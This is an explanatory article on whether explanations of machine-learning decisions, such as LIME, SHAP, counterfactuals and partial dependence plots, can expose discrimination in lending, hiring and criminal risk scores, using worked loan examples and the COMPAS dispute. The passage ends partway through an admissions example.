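# Explanations as a Safeguard Against Unfair Automated Decisions

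## Why were explanations expected to expose unfair decisions?

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or a treatment. These systems derive a decision rule, called a model, from records of past cases, and the model can be too complicated for anyone to read. An explanation is an account of why the model reached a particular result. One of the most common reasons researchers and legislators give for requiring explanations is protection against discrimination. They argue that if a person's race or sex counted against them, an explanation should reveal it.

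When a bank refuses a woman a loan, US law entitles her to an adverse action notice, a statement of the bank's reasons. Hers might give two: "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Both come from the sample form in the federal rules, which *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) reproduces. She may simply want to know what to change before she applies again. But she may also have questions that the notice doesn't answer, such as whether a man with the same file would have got the loan, whether these two reasons were really the ones that mattered, and whether the bank's rule about employment turns away a lot of women who took time off to raise children.

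### The terms of the problem

The law forbids basing certain decisions on protected attributes, such as race, sex, age or disability. A proxy is a permitted input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) give the usual example in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. If a district has many minority residents, a lender that uses location will in effect take race into account, even if its data doesn't include race.

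Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. A bank does this if it rejects a woman but would have approved a man with an identical file. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. A bank that requires five years of unbroken employment may reject more women than men, even if it never considers sex. In US law, as Selbst and Barocas summarise it, the bank can defend such a rule with a legitimate business reason, unless an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative exists.

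A common measure of impact is the selection-rate ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by that of the most favoured group. If the bank approves 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.70. US agencies that enforce employment law usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Anyone who has the decisions and the applicants' sex can compute the ratio without knowing how the model works.

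A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes transparency, where a person can understand the model's mechanism, from post-hoc explanation, where a separate method produces an account of the decision after training. A post-hoc explanation may be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton adds that the reasons people give for their own decisions are also post-hoc, since we may decide by one process and explain by another.

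### An older idea from credit law

The hope that having to give reasons will keep decision-makers honest is older than machine learning. In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, the US Congress put the ban on discrimination and the duty to give reasons for refusing credit in the same section. According to the Senate report on the bill, which Selbst and Barocas quote, the law would effectively discourage discrimination "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions."

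This is an argument about deterrence. A loan officer who has to write down his reasons will hesitate to refuse someone for a reason he cannot put in writing. A model cannot be deterred this way, so when researchers applied the idea to automated decisions, they needed the stronger claim that an explanation would reveal what the model had done.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a commercial score sold by the company Northpointe that rates a defendant's likelihood of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts and probation services in several US states were using it when the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation *Machine Bias* in May 2016. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The figures below come from the counts in a companion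 article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

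The journalists stressed the two error rates in the middle of the table. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. ProPublica found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. The selection-rate ratio is also low, at 0.63, since 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants got the favourable "low" rating.

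Northpointe rejected the analysis, and the last row of the table supports a defence of the score. A higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten of the people who received it did reoffend. The two positions are compatible as arithmetic. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, v for the share of higher-risk ratings that prove right, and m for the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then, within any group:

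share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher risk = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For Black defendants this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%. For white defendants it gives 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. The first factor depends only on how often each group reoffends. If the groups reoffend at different rates, a score with the same v and m for both must produce different false alarm rates, unless it is perfect or useless. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, state more generally that the main statistical definitions of fairness cannot all hold in one model outside such extreme cases. The dispute over COMPAS was therefore partly about which definition should count, and no explanation of the score could have settled that.

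Explanations were expected to help because Northpointe did not publish its calculations. As a result, Angwin and colleagues wrote, neither defendants nor the public could see what might be driving the disparity. Yet the journalists had found the disparity without any explanation, from public records of scores and arrests. A list of inputs would not have revealed the cause either. The score drew on 137 questions, about such things as a parent's time in jail or friends' drug use, and race was not one of them. Tim Brennan, a founder of the company, told the reporters that it was difficult to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that accuracy falls if one leaves them out. A good explanation might have shown which answers produced the disparity, which would have been useful, though less so than exposing the disparity in the first place.

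### What researchers expected explanations to add

Goodman and Flaxman turned to explanations because they saw problems with restricting the data a system may use. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. If the rule covers only the sensitive variables themselves, decisions can still rely on proxies for them. If it covers everything that correlates with those variables, a lender might have nothing useful to predict from. Goodman and Flaxman therefore proposed understanding how discrimination arises in the particular system. At a minimum, they said, an explanation should let people tell whether the model is more or less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority.

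They also showed that the causes can be odd. In their simulation everyone has the same 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race, so the repayment records show no prejudice. A cautious lender estimates each applicant's chance from 500 past cases and lends only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values around the estimate) is above 90%. All white applicants get loans. Non-white applicants get none when they make up less than 30% of the population, because the lender has fewer past cases for them and the interval is therefore wider.

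Lipton traced the demand for explanations to goals that ordinary test scores miss. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and lawful, but ethics and legality are hard to turn into a number for a computer to maximise. Accuracy offers little assurance that a model does not discriminate, so people who care about fairness ask to see its reasons. Lipton was describing this demand more than endorsing it, and warned in the same paper that developers may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading explanations. Lipton pointed to college admissions and hiring, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

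A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made the most general statement of the argument in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. People may want a "fair" loan classifier without being able to define fairness, or they may guard against the biases they have thought of and miss others. If the system can explain its reasoning, they wrote, people can "verify whether that reasoning is sound". They conceded that where researchers had formalised fairness, the work had flourished without interpretability. On this view, explanations are for finding the unfairness that nobody thought to test for. They also suggested that detecting bias may call for a global explanation, which describes the patterns in a model as a whole, while a refused applicant needs a local explanation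 of her own case. If they are right, a notice explaining her refusal is the wrong kind of explanation for finding out how the model treats women in general.

The most vivid evidence that explanations could expose faults came from a case unrelated to discrimination. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a post-hoc method that identifies the parts of an input that most influenced a single prediction. In one example, a classifier sorted internet posts by whether they were about atheism or Christianity. It scored 94% on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers, a fault that the test score had hidden. Its accuracy was 57% on new web pages about the two subjects.

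In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the relevant patches of each image, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

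The paper is about trust and never discusses race, sex or fairness. Much of the argument's appeal here comes from how easily "sex" can be substituted for "snow". The paper's conditions also made the fault easier to detect. Everyone agrees that snow does not make an animal a wolf, the readers had relevant training, and nobody stood to gain from hiding the fault. "Length of employment" on a refusal letter is much harder to judge, because it might be a sound reason, a proxy for sex, or both.

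### The argument in five premises

None of these works sets out every step between an explanation and a fairer decision. The following reconstruction does, but no single author has defended it in this form.

1. Unfairness shows up as reliance on a protected attribute. If the bank's model is unfair to women, then sex is among the things that moved its decisions.
2. The explanation reports what the model relied on. If sex moved the decision, sex appears in the explanation, and if it did not, sex does not appear.
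3. The provider, meaning the organisation that runs the system and issues the explanation, gives it honestly. The bank does not engage in fairwashing, that is, giving explanations that make an unfair system look fair.
4. A reader recognises the problem. The applicant, or an auditor who checks the system from outside, sees that sex counted and understands that it should not have.
5. The reader can act on it. She can contest the refusal, or someone with authority over the bank can make it change the model.

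Which premises matter depends on whether the explanation names sex as a factor. If it does, the applicant has grounds for complaint even if most unfairness takes other forms, so long as the explanation is accurate and somebody will listen to her. An explanation that does not name sex clears the bank only if unfairness always takes the form of reliance on sex, the explanation is faithful to the model and the bank has been honest. An explanation can therefore be decent evidence of discrimination but poor evidence of its absence. The following sections test the premises against definitions, experiments and law.

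Explanations would still have a purpose even if the argument that they expose unfair decisions failed. Selbst and Barocas distinguish three motives for wanting them: to expose the basis of a decision, to respect the person's dignity, and to help the person get a better result next time. The last two do not depend on catching discrimination. Selbst and Barocas are sceptical about the first, because readers have only intuition to judge a model from its description. Intuition can identify a plainly bad reason, but it is little help when a pattern is merely strange.

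### Seven versions of the claim

Research papers rarely spell out the argument in even this much detail. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles that make claims about explanations and fairness, and sorts the claims into seven kinds. It separates formal fairness, which can be computed (as equal selection rates, for instance), from perceived fairness, which depends on what people think and feel. It also separates using an explanation to learn about unfairness from using it to change something.

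| Explanations are said to... | An objection from the survey |
|---|---|
| help achieve fairness in general | A model can be open to inspection and still unfair |
| let people report on formal fairness | Low weight on a sensitive attribute does not guarantee equal outcomes |
| let people analyse the sources of formal unfairness | The analysis presupposes a definition of unfairness, often an unstated one |
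| let people reduce formal unfairness | Ignoring differences between groups can make matters worse for the minority |
| inform people's judgement of fairness | Explanations can mislead, sometimes without anyone intending it |
| improve people's perception of fairness | People may come to trust a system that treats them unfairly |
| let people put their own idea of fairness into practice | Current methods have shown limited benefit to the people who oversee decisions |

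Deck and colleagues found many of the claims about explainability and fairness vague and simplistic. Some articles treat understanding a system as a precondition of its fairness, and others treat explainability as a way to guarantee fairness. Both views go too far, because people can check some kinds of fairness from outcomes alone, and a fully understandable model can still be unjust. Many articles also count any use of a sensitive attribute as unfair without saying why, or expect more of explanation methods than they can deliver. Deck and colleagues ask anyone making such a claim to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method promotes it, and who benefits. For example, evidence that a notice helps a refused applicant detect disparate treatment does not show that a global explanation helps a regulator find disparate impact.

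The figure of 175 cannot show how widely the field shares this optimism, because the survey included only articles that made such a claim. The survey's main database search also ended in September 2022, before most of the work on language models that write out reasons for their own decisions.

More recent accounts are more cautious about whether explanations can expose unfair decisions. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) treats explanations in hiring and credit scoring as a diagnosis, which has to distinguish bias that the system produces from bias that mirrors inequality in society. Developers can correct the first kind in the software, but the second requires action by society. According to the paper, the diagnosis depends on whether anyone provides the explanations, what resources the audience has, and how good the methods are. Even if a bank met all these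 conditions and accurately told a refused applicant how her work history counted against her, she would still have to find out whether the problem was the model or the labour market that produced its data.

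## How is an explanation of a decision computed?

The argument's second premise is that an explanation shows what the model relied on. Researchers have defined "relied on" through several different calculations, which can give conflicting results for the same refusal. Four well-known methods are LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and partial dependence plots. All four can be used without looking inside the model. The software feeds it inputs, records the outputs and summarises the pattern. The methods differ in which inputs they try and how they summarise the results.

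### A loan score to try them on

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the following rule and approves anyone who reaches 50.

score = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands + 10 if the applicant owns a home − 15 if the applicant has defaulted before

One applicant earns 40, rents her home and has never defaulted. She scores 20 + 20 = 40, so the bank refuses her. Applicants earn 50 on average, 60% own homes and 20% have defaulted, so the mean score is 20 + 25 + 6 − 3 = 48.

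This model is interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to read its rule directly. Nobody needs an explanation method for it, but it is useful for testing such methods because anyone can compare their output with the rule.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME is the method that showed the wolf predictions depended on snow. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line for cases close to a particular person. It works in five steps.

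1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file, with other incomes, for instance, or with a home.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real file.
4. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, so that the heavily weighted copies count most.
5. Report the coefficients of the simple model as the explanation.

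The result is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the decision. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the applicant's file and z is an altered copy, and the sum runs over all the copies. The real model's output is f(z) and the simple model's is g(z). D(x, z) is the distance between the file and the copy, and σ sets how fast the weight π falls as that distance grows. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to cap the number of inputs in the explanation. They made their altered copies by removing words from documents and greying out patches of images.

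For the loan score, a fit that can use all three inputs gives weights of 0.5 per thousand of income, +10 for owning a home and −15 for a default. These match the bank's own weights because its rule is linear. They describe how the score would change if an input changed, so default gets −15 even though this applicant has never defaulted.

Real models are generally nonlinear. If a model is strongly nonlinear even for inputs close to the applicant's, no weighted sum will have high fidelity, meaning that it will not closely match what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The explanation also depends partly on chance, because the copies are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a paper on uncertainty in LIME, lists this sampling as one reason to doubt a LIME result.

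### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP uses the formula to divide the gap between an applicant's score and a baseline, normally the mean score, among the inputs.

A clerk could learn the applicant's details one at a time and update the expected score after each. Before he knows anything, he expects 48. He learns that she earns 40, below the average of 50, and lowers his estimate by 5 to 43. Then he learns that she rents, so he subtracts the 6 points he had expected for homeownership (60% of 10) and gets 37. Finally, he learns that she has never defaulted, so he adds back the 3 points he had deducted for that risk and gets 40.

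| Input | Calculation | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 40 | 0.5 × (40 − 50) | −5 |
| Renting | 10 × (0 − 0.6) | −6 |
| No prior default | −15 × (0 − 0.2) | +3 |
| Total | 40 − 48 | −8 |

The order makes no difference here, because the rule simply adds points and the example treats the inputs as independent of each other. In most models the order does matter. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order, using the Shapley value:

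φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and S runs through every group of inputs that leaves out input i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when the clerk knows only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, where the exclamation marks denote factorials. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when the clerk also learns input i.

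Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to divide the gap that meets three conditions. The parts must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input must not lose credit when a change to the model makes it matter more. They also showed that LIME's weighted fit produces Shapley values under one choice of weights, but not under the weights LIME normally uses. The proof shows how to divide the gap once somebody has decided what counts as the absence of an input, but not how to make that decision.

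The formula can be computed exactly for three inputs, which form eight groups. Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups, so software usually computes an estimate from a sample of them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which approximate SHAP explains the same credit decision twice, with different random seeds, and yields two different sets of "important" inputs.

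### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest approved file

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. Two are available to this applicant:

- "With an income of 60, you would have been approved", since 20 + 30 = 50.
- "If you had owned a home, you would have been approved", since 20 + 20 + 10 = 50.

Both are true. Neither mentions the other, so a letter with only the first would give no sign that homeownership counts at all.

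Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method partly because an applicant can use the answer without understanding the model. They find the counterfactual by searching for an invented file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target score is y′, here 50. The first term penalises files that miss the target and the second penalises files that are far from the applicant's own. The software raises λ until the invented file comes close enough to the target. For the distance d they suggest adding up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each change by that input's typical spread:

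d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values of input k from the median value. A change of 20 in income counts for less when incomes vary widely than when nearly everyone earns about the same. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two inputs, and such answers are easier to put in a letter.

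People read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that a balance above $14,000 would do at least as well. More income never hurts under the simple score above, but either assumption can fail with a complicated model, and she cannot tell which kind the bank uses. Günther and colleagues want the provider to state these limits. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 marks and adds that this works only if she does not open a checking account.

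### Partial dependence plots: the average over everyone

The methods so far explain one person's result. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced a method that describes the model as a whole. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one varies a single input:

PD(s) = (1/n) × Σ f(s, cᵢ)

In this formula s is the value under study, n is the number of people in the data, and cᵢ stands for all the other details of person i. To study homeownership, the software first records every applicant as a renter, whatever the truth, and averages the scores. It then records every applicant as an owner and averages again. For the bank's rule the two averages are

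- all renters: 20 + 25 + 0 − 3 = 42
- all owners: 20 + 25 + 10 − 3 = 52

The difference is 10, exactly what the rule awards. Friedman showed that the method is this accurate whenever the model adds the input's effect to everything else. If an input's effect depends on another input, averaging can hide the effect. Suppose another bank's model added 10 points for men who owned a home and subtracted 10 points for women who did. With equal numbers of men and women, the plot for homeownership would be flat. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposes drawing a separate curve for each person. In this example, half the curves would rise and half would fall.

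### What the formulas leave to the provider

None of this arithmetic is in dispute, but each formula contains a blank that the provider has to fill in.

Of the choices left open, the baseline matters most for a refusal letter. When the applicant is compared with the average applicant, renting (−6) is the main reason for the refusal, ahead of income (−5). She could instead be compared with people who only just passed. If they earn 60 on average, 40% of them own homes and 20% have defaulted, their mean score is 51. Income then contributes −10 and renting −4, so income becomes the main reason, even though the bank's rule and her file are unchanged.

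US regulators accept both comparisons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rules on refusal notices, lets a lender pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or of all applicants. For a score that adds up points, this is the same subtraction as in the SHAP table. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) extends the idea to complex models. In its method, the lender picks a reference point among acceptable files and divides the difference in predicted default risk among the inputs. The lender may also decide which inputs to group together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a version in which several measures of credit history form a single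 factor, so they are considered for the notice as one reason.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit records to test how often the choice of baseline changes the leading reason for a refusal. They compared each refused applicant with 50 who had only just passed, first picking the 50 at random and then picking those whom the model treated as most similar. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%, so the comparison group mattered far more than errors in the model.

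In the simulation's most extreme case, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. Compared with the random group, late payment was by far the main reason, and credit use counted slightly in her favour. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late but used only 27% of their limits on average, so credit use became the main reason. The simulation shows that two honest letters about one decision can give different main reasons, but it cannot establish how often this happens with real lenders.

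In LIME the provider sets the neighbourhood. This choice made no difference when LIME explained the bank's score, but it matters when LIME explains the yes-or-no decision. For example, LIME might use equally weighted copies of the applicant's file that differ only in income. If the incomes run from 30 to 50 thousand, the bank refuses every copy and the fitted line is flat, so income appears not to matter. If they run from 0 to 80 thousand, a quarter of the copies pass, and each extra thousand appears to add 1.4 percentage points to the chance of approval. Wachter and colleagues found that estimates from such local models vary widely even with a single input.

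To find the nearest counterfactual, the provider has to define distance. The recommended formula fails on homeownership because it divides by the MAD, which is zero when 60% of applicants own homes and more than half are therefore at the median. The bank must decide how big a step it is from renting to owning. If it counts that step as one unit and the MAD of income is 10, a raise of 20 is two units and owning a home is the nearest counterfactual. If the MAD is 25, the same raise is only 0.8 units and becomes the nearest. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make the same point about two lenders with different data. One might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the job and the other $10,000, so they could give the same person different explanations.

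Wachter and colleagues illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, an entrance exam and earlier grades. They computed the changes that would give each student an average prediction. When the distance ignored differences in scale, the counterfactuals gave one student a grade-point average of 8.4 and another −1.6. With the MAD distance, earlier grades stayed the same and only the exam score changed, except that the counterfactuals for both Black students in the example also changed their race to white. Wachter and colleagues take that as evidence that the prediction depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

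Even after settling on a distance, the provider may have several counterfactuals to choose from. Barocas and colleagues doubt that any formula can make this choice well, because the best advice depends on the applicant's life. Finding a better-paid job could raise her income but also reset her length of employment, which may count against her. They also point out that advice about what is easiest to change can conceal that the decision depended largely on something nobody can change, such as race. Nothing in the method stops a lender from choosing the counterfactual that suits its interests, including the one that makes the lender look fairest.

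### Records that no applicant could have

Partial dependence plots, SHAP and LIME can all run the model on unrealistic applicants. To compute a partial dependence plot for housing status, the software sets every applicant to "homeowner", including those with hardly any income. The common version of SHAP, which treats inputs as independent, combines one person's income with another's housing and a third's repayment history. LIME's altered copies of an applicant can be just as implausible. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, notes that correlated inputs are extremely common in real data, and that partial dependence then averages over cases that are unlikely to occur.

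Some combinations of values are impossible. The applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's extreme case owed $16,229 on a limit of $30,809, or 53% of it. If the software replaced only her limit with the random group's average of $15,936, her file would show a debt larger than the limit but still list 53% use. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by always swapping debt, limit and percentage together, though they do not check whether other combinations are plausible.

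The model has learned nothing from people like the ones such records describe, so its output for them may be arbitrary. That output still goes into the explanation of a real person's refusal. How much harm this does depends on the model. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the model's errors on the mixed records were about as large as its errors on real refused applicants, which is reassuring for that set-up. A provider who wants to mislead has more scope to distort the explanation, since the model's behaviour on impossible people affects no actual decision.

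The alternative is to average only over realistic records, but this mixes the effect of one input with the effects of whatever goes along with it. Suppose that homeowners in the example earn 60 on average and renters 35. Actual owners then average 57 points and renters 34.5. Only 10 points of that 22.5-point gap come from owning a home, and the rest come from income. Friedman rejected this kind of average for partial dependence for this reason. A later method, accumulated local effects, is a compromise. As *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) explains, it measures how the prediction changes over small intervals of the input, using only people whose values are already in each interval, and adds up the changes.

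SHAP requires the same choice. Lundberg and Lee defined it with realistic averages, then offered a shortcut that treats inputs as independent. According to Günther and colleagues, the widely used software package uses the shortcut. If 30% of people who earn 40 own homes, and defaults are unrelated to either income or housing, the realistic version gives the applicant −2.75 for income and −8.25 for renting. The shortcut gave −5 and −6. With the +3 for no default, both sets add up to −8. The realistic version can also assign a number to an input the model never uses, if that input is correlated with one it does use. If race were correlated with homeownership, the realistic version could therefore attribute part of the refusal to race even if the model never used it, while the shortcut would give race zero.

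## If an explanation gives race or sex no weight, is the decision fair?

A bank cannot show that its decisions are fair just by showing that they gave race and sex no weight. The argument for explanations rests on the premise that unfairness shows up as reliance on a protected attribute, but a model can ignore both race and sex and still approve one group four times as often as another. A model that uses race openly can also be more accurate about a disadvantaged group than one that ignores it.

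### A bank that looks only at postcodes

Suppose a bank approves every applicant who lives in one postcode (Z = 1) and refuses everyone else. Half of its applicants belong to group 1 (G = 1) and half to group 0. The approved postcode is home to 80% of the applicants in group 1 and 20% of those in group 0. Those are also the bank's approval rates for the two groups, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

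SHAP can explain why an applicant in group 1 who lives in the favoured postcode was approved. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, her result exceeds the mean of 0.5 by 0.5, and SHAP divides that difference between her group and her postcode. A clerk who learns these facts about her would expect the following results.

| What the clerk knows | Inputs varied independently | Correlations kept |
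|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Her group | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Her postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one entry. If the clerk treats the inputs as independent, her group tells him nothing about where she lives. If he keeps the correlations, he knows that 80% of group 1 live in the favoured postcode. SHAP then averages what each input adds over the two possible orders:

- Independent, group: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0
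- Independent, postcode: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
- Correlations kept, group: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15
- Correlations kept, postcode: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

For a refused member of group 0 who lives elsewhere, the numbers are the same but negative. Using the independent version, the bank could honestly tell him that his group had no weight in the decision.

### Two versions of SHAP answer two questions

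The independent version measures how the prediction would change if someone altered this input and left the others alone. The version that keeps correlations measures how much learning this input changes the expected prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) draw this distinction in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of each other. In the postcode case, the first change is zero and the second is large.

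Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub and set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the independent version to rank the inputs. That makes it the better choice for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

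In a second test, they predicted deaths within five years from health survey data, using a model that did not include body mass index. The version that keeps correlations still gave body mass index some importance. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a two-input example much like the postcode case and calls this kind of result misleading. It is misleading for an engineer who wants to know what the model computes, but it could be useful to someone looking for discrimination. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to spot dependence on an attribute that the developer left out, though they add that a plain check of correlations would also work.

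However, a number above zero for the applicant's group does not show that the bank considered it. Suppose the bank approved everyone in group 1 and ignored postcodes. For the same applicant, the version that keeps correlations would then give 0.35 to her group and 0.15 to her postcode. Both inputs get a share whichever one the bank uses.

This version can also miss a dependence entirely. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which an input takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. People at −2 and 2 belong to one group and those at −1 and 1 to the other, and the model's score depends only on this input. Both groups have the same average score, so knowing someone's group does not change their expected score. Both versions of SHAP assign group membership a value of zero. Yet if the score equals the input and a bank approves scores above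 1.5, it will accept half of one group and nobody from the other.

Mougan and colleagues also proved that the premise holds when the model is linear and its inputs, including the protected attribute, are independent of each other. In that case, a SHAP value of zero for the attribute means that the scores have the same distribution in every group. But independence means that no other input is a proxy for the attribute, which is rarely true of data about people.

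### Fairness through unawareness

Researchers call leaving protected attributes out of a model "fairness through unawareness". It ensures that the independent version of SHAP will give race or sex no weight, but it leaves proxies in place. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can reveal it through a combination of visits. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) proposes measuring how much gender information remains by training a second model to predict gender from the supposedly neutral inputs. In the postcode case, such a model would predict an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time.

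The same problem appears in real loan data. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, using models that excluded sensitive attributes. A logistic regression, a fairly simple model, had a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group defined by ethnicity and social position. A neural network predicted defaults better, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58. A regulator could read through the logistic regression and confirm that it contained no sensitive attribute, even though its ratio was 0.67.

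A low ratio does not prove that a model is unfair, since groups may repay at different rates. But the logistic regression's approval rate for creditworthy applicants was 16.5 percentage points lower in the marginalised group, so the disparity also affected people who would have repaid.

Alcarva could raise the ratio to about 0.85 with a small loss of accuracy. One method, reweighing, gives past cases more or less weight in training depending on the applicant's group. Another, adversarial debiasing, penalises the model when a second model can predict the applicant's group from the first model's output. Both methods require data on past applicants' groups, so a lender that refuses to collect that data can't use them.

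Race can have a tiny weight even when it is among the inputs. *FairLint-DL* (2026), a paper about a tool for finding bias in software, reports a SHAP importance of 0.010 for race in a model trained on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. Yet the selection rate for one racial group was only 0.564 times the rate for another. The tool trains its own neural network, so these figures don't describe any system that a bank or employer uses.

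To remove proxies as well, developers would first have to agree on what counts as one. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), the US Federal Reserve defines a proxy narrowly, as an input that predicts the outcome only because of its association with a demographic group. A postcode that also reflected local unemployment might fall outside that definition and still put one group at a disadvantage. The paper adds that there is no settled way to measure how closely an input is associated with a group, or to decide what level of association is too high.

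Removing information can also make decisions less fair. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes an employer that records which high school applicants attended but not their grades. Because US schools are segregated and minority students on average attend worse ones, the model may rank few minority applicants highly. If the employer adds grades, the model can pick out students who did well at a poor school. An explanation of the model without grades might list "high school" but not race, and the remedy would be to collect more data.

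### When using the attribute helps

Suppose a college admits everyone with a test score of at least 60. Groups A and B are the same size and equally able. In each, half the applicants deserve a score of 50, 30% deserve 60 and 20% deserve 70. The test measures group A correctly but scores everyone in group B 10 points too low. Deck and colleagues mention that this can happen when some applicants can afford preparation and a second attempt while others can't. The college could ignore group membership or add 10 points to every score in group B.

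| | Ignores the group | Adds 10 points for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from group A | 50% | 50% |
| Admitted from group B | 20% | 50% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| SHAP value of group membership, in points | 0 for everyone | +5 in group B, −5 in group A |

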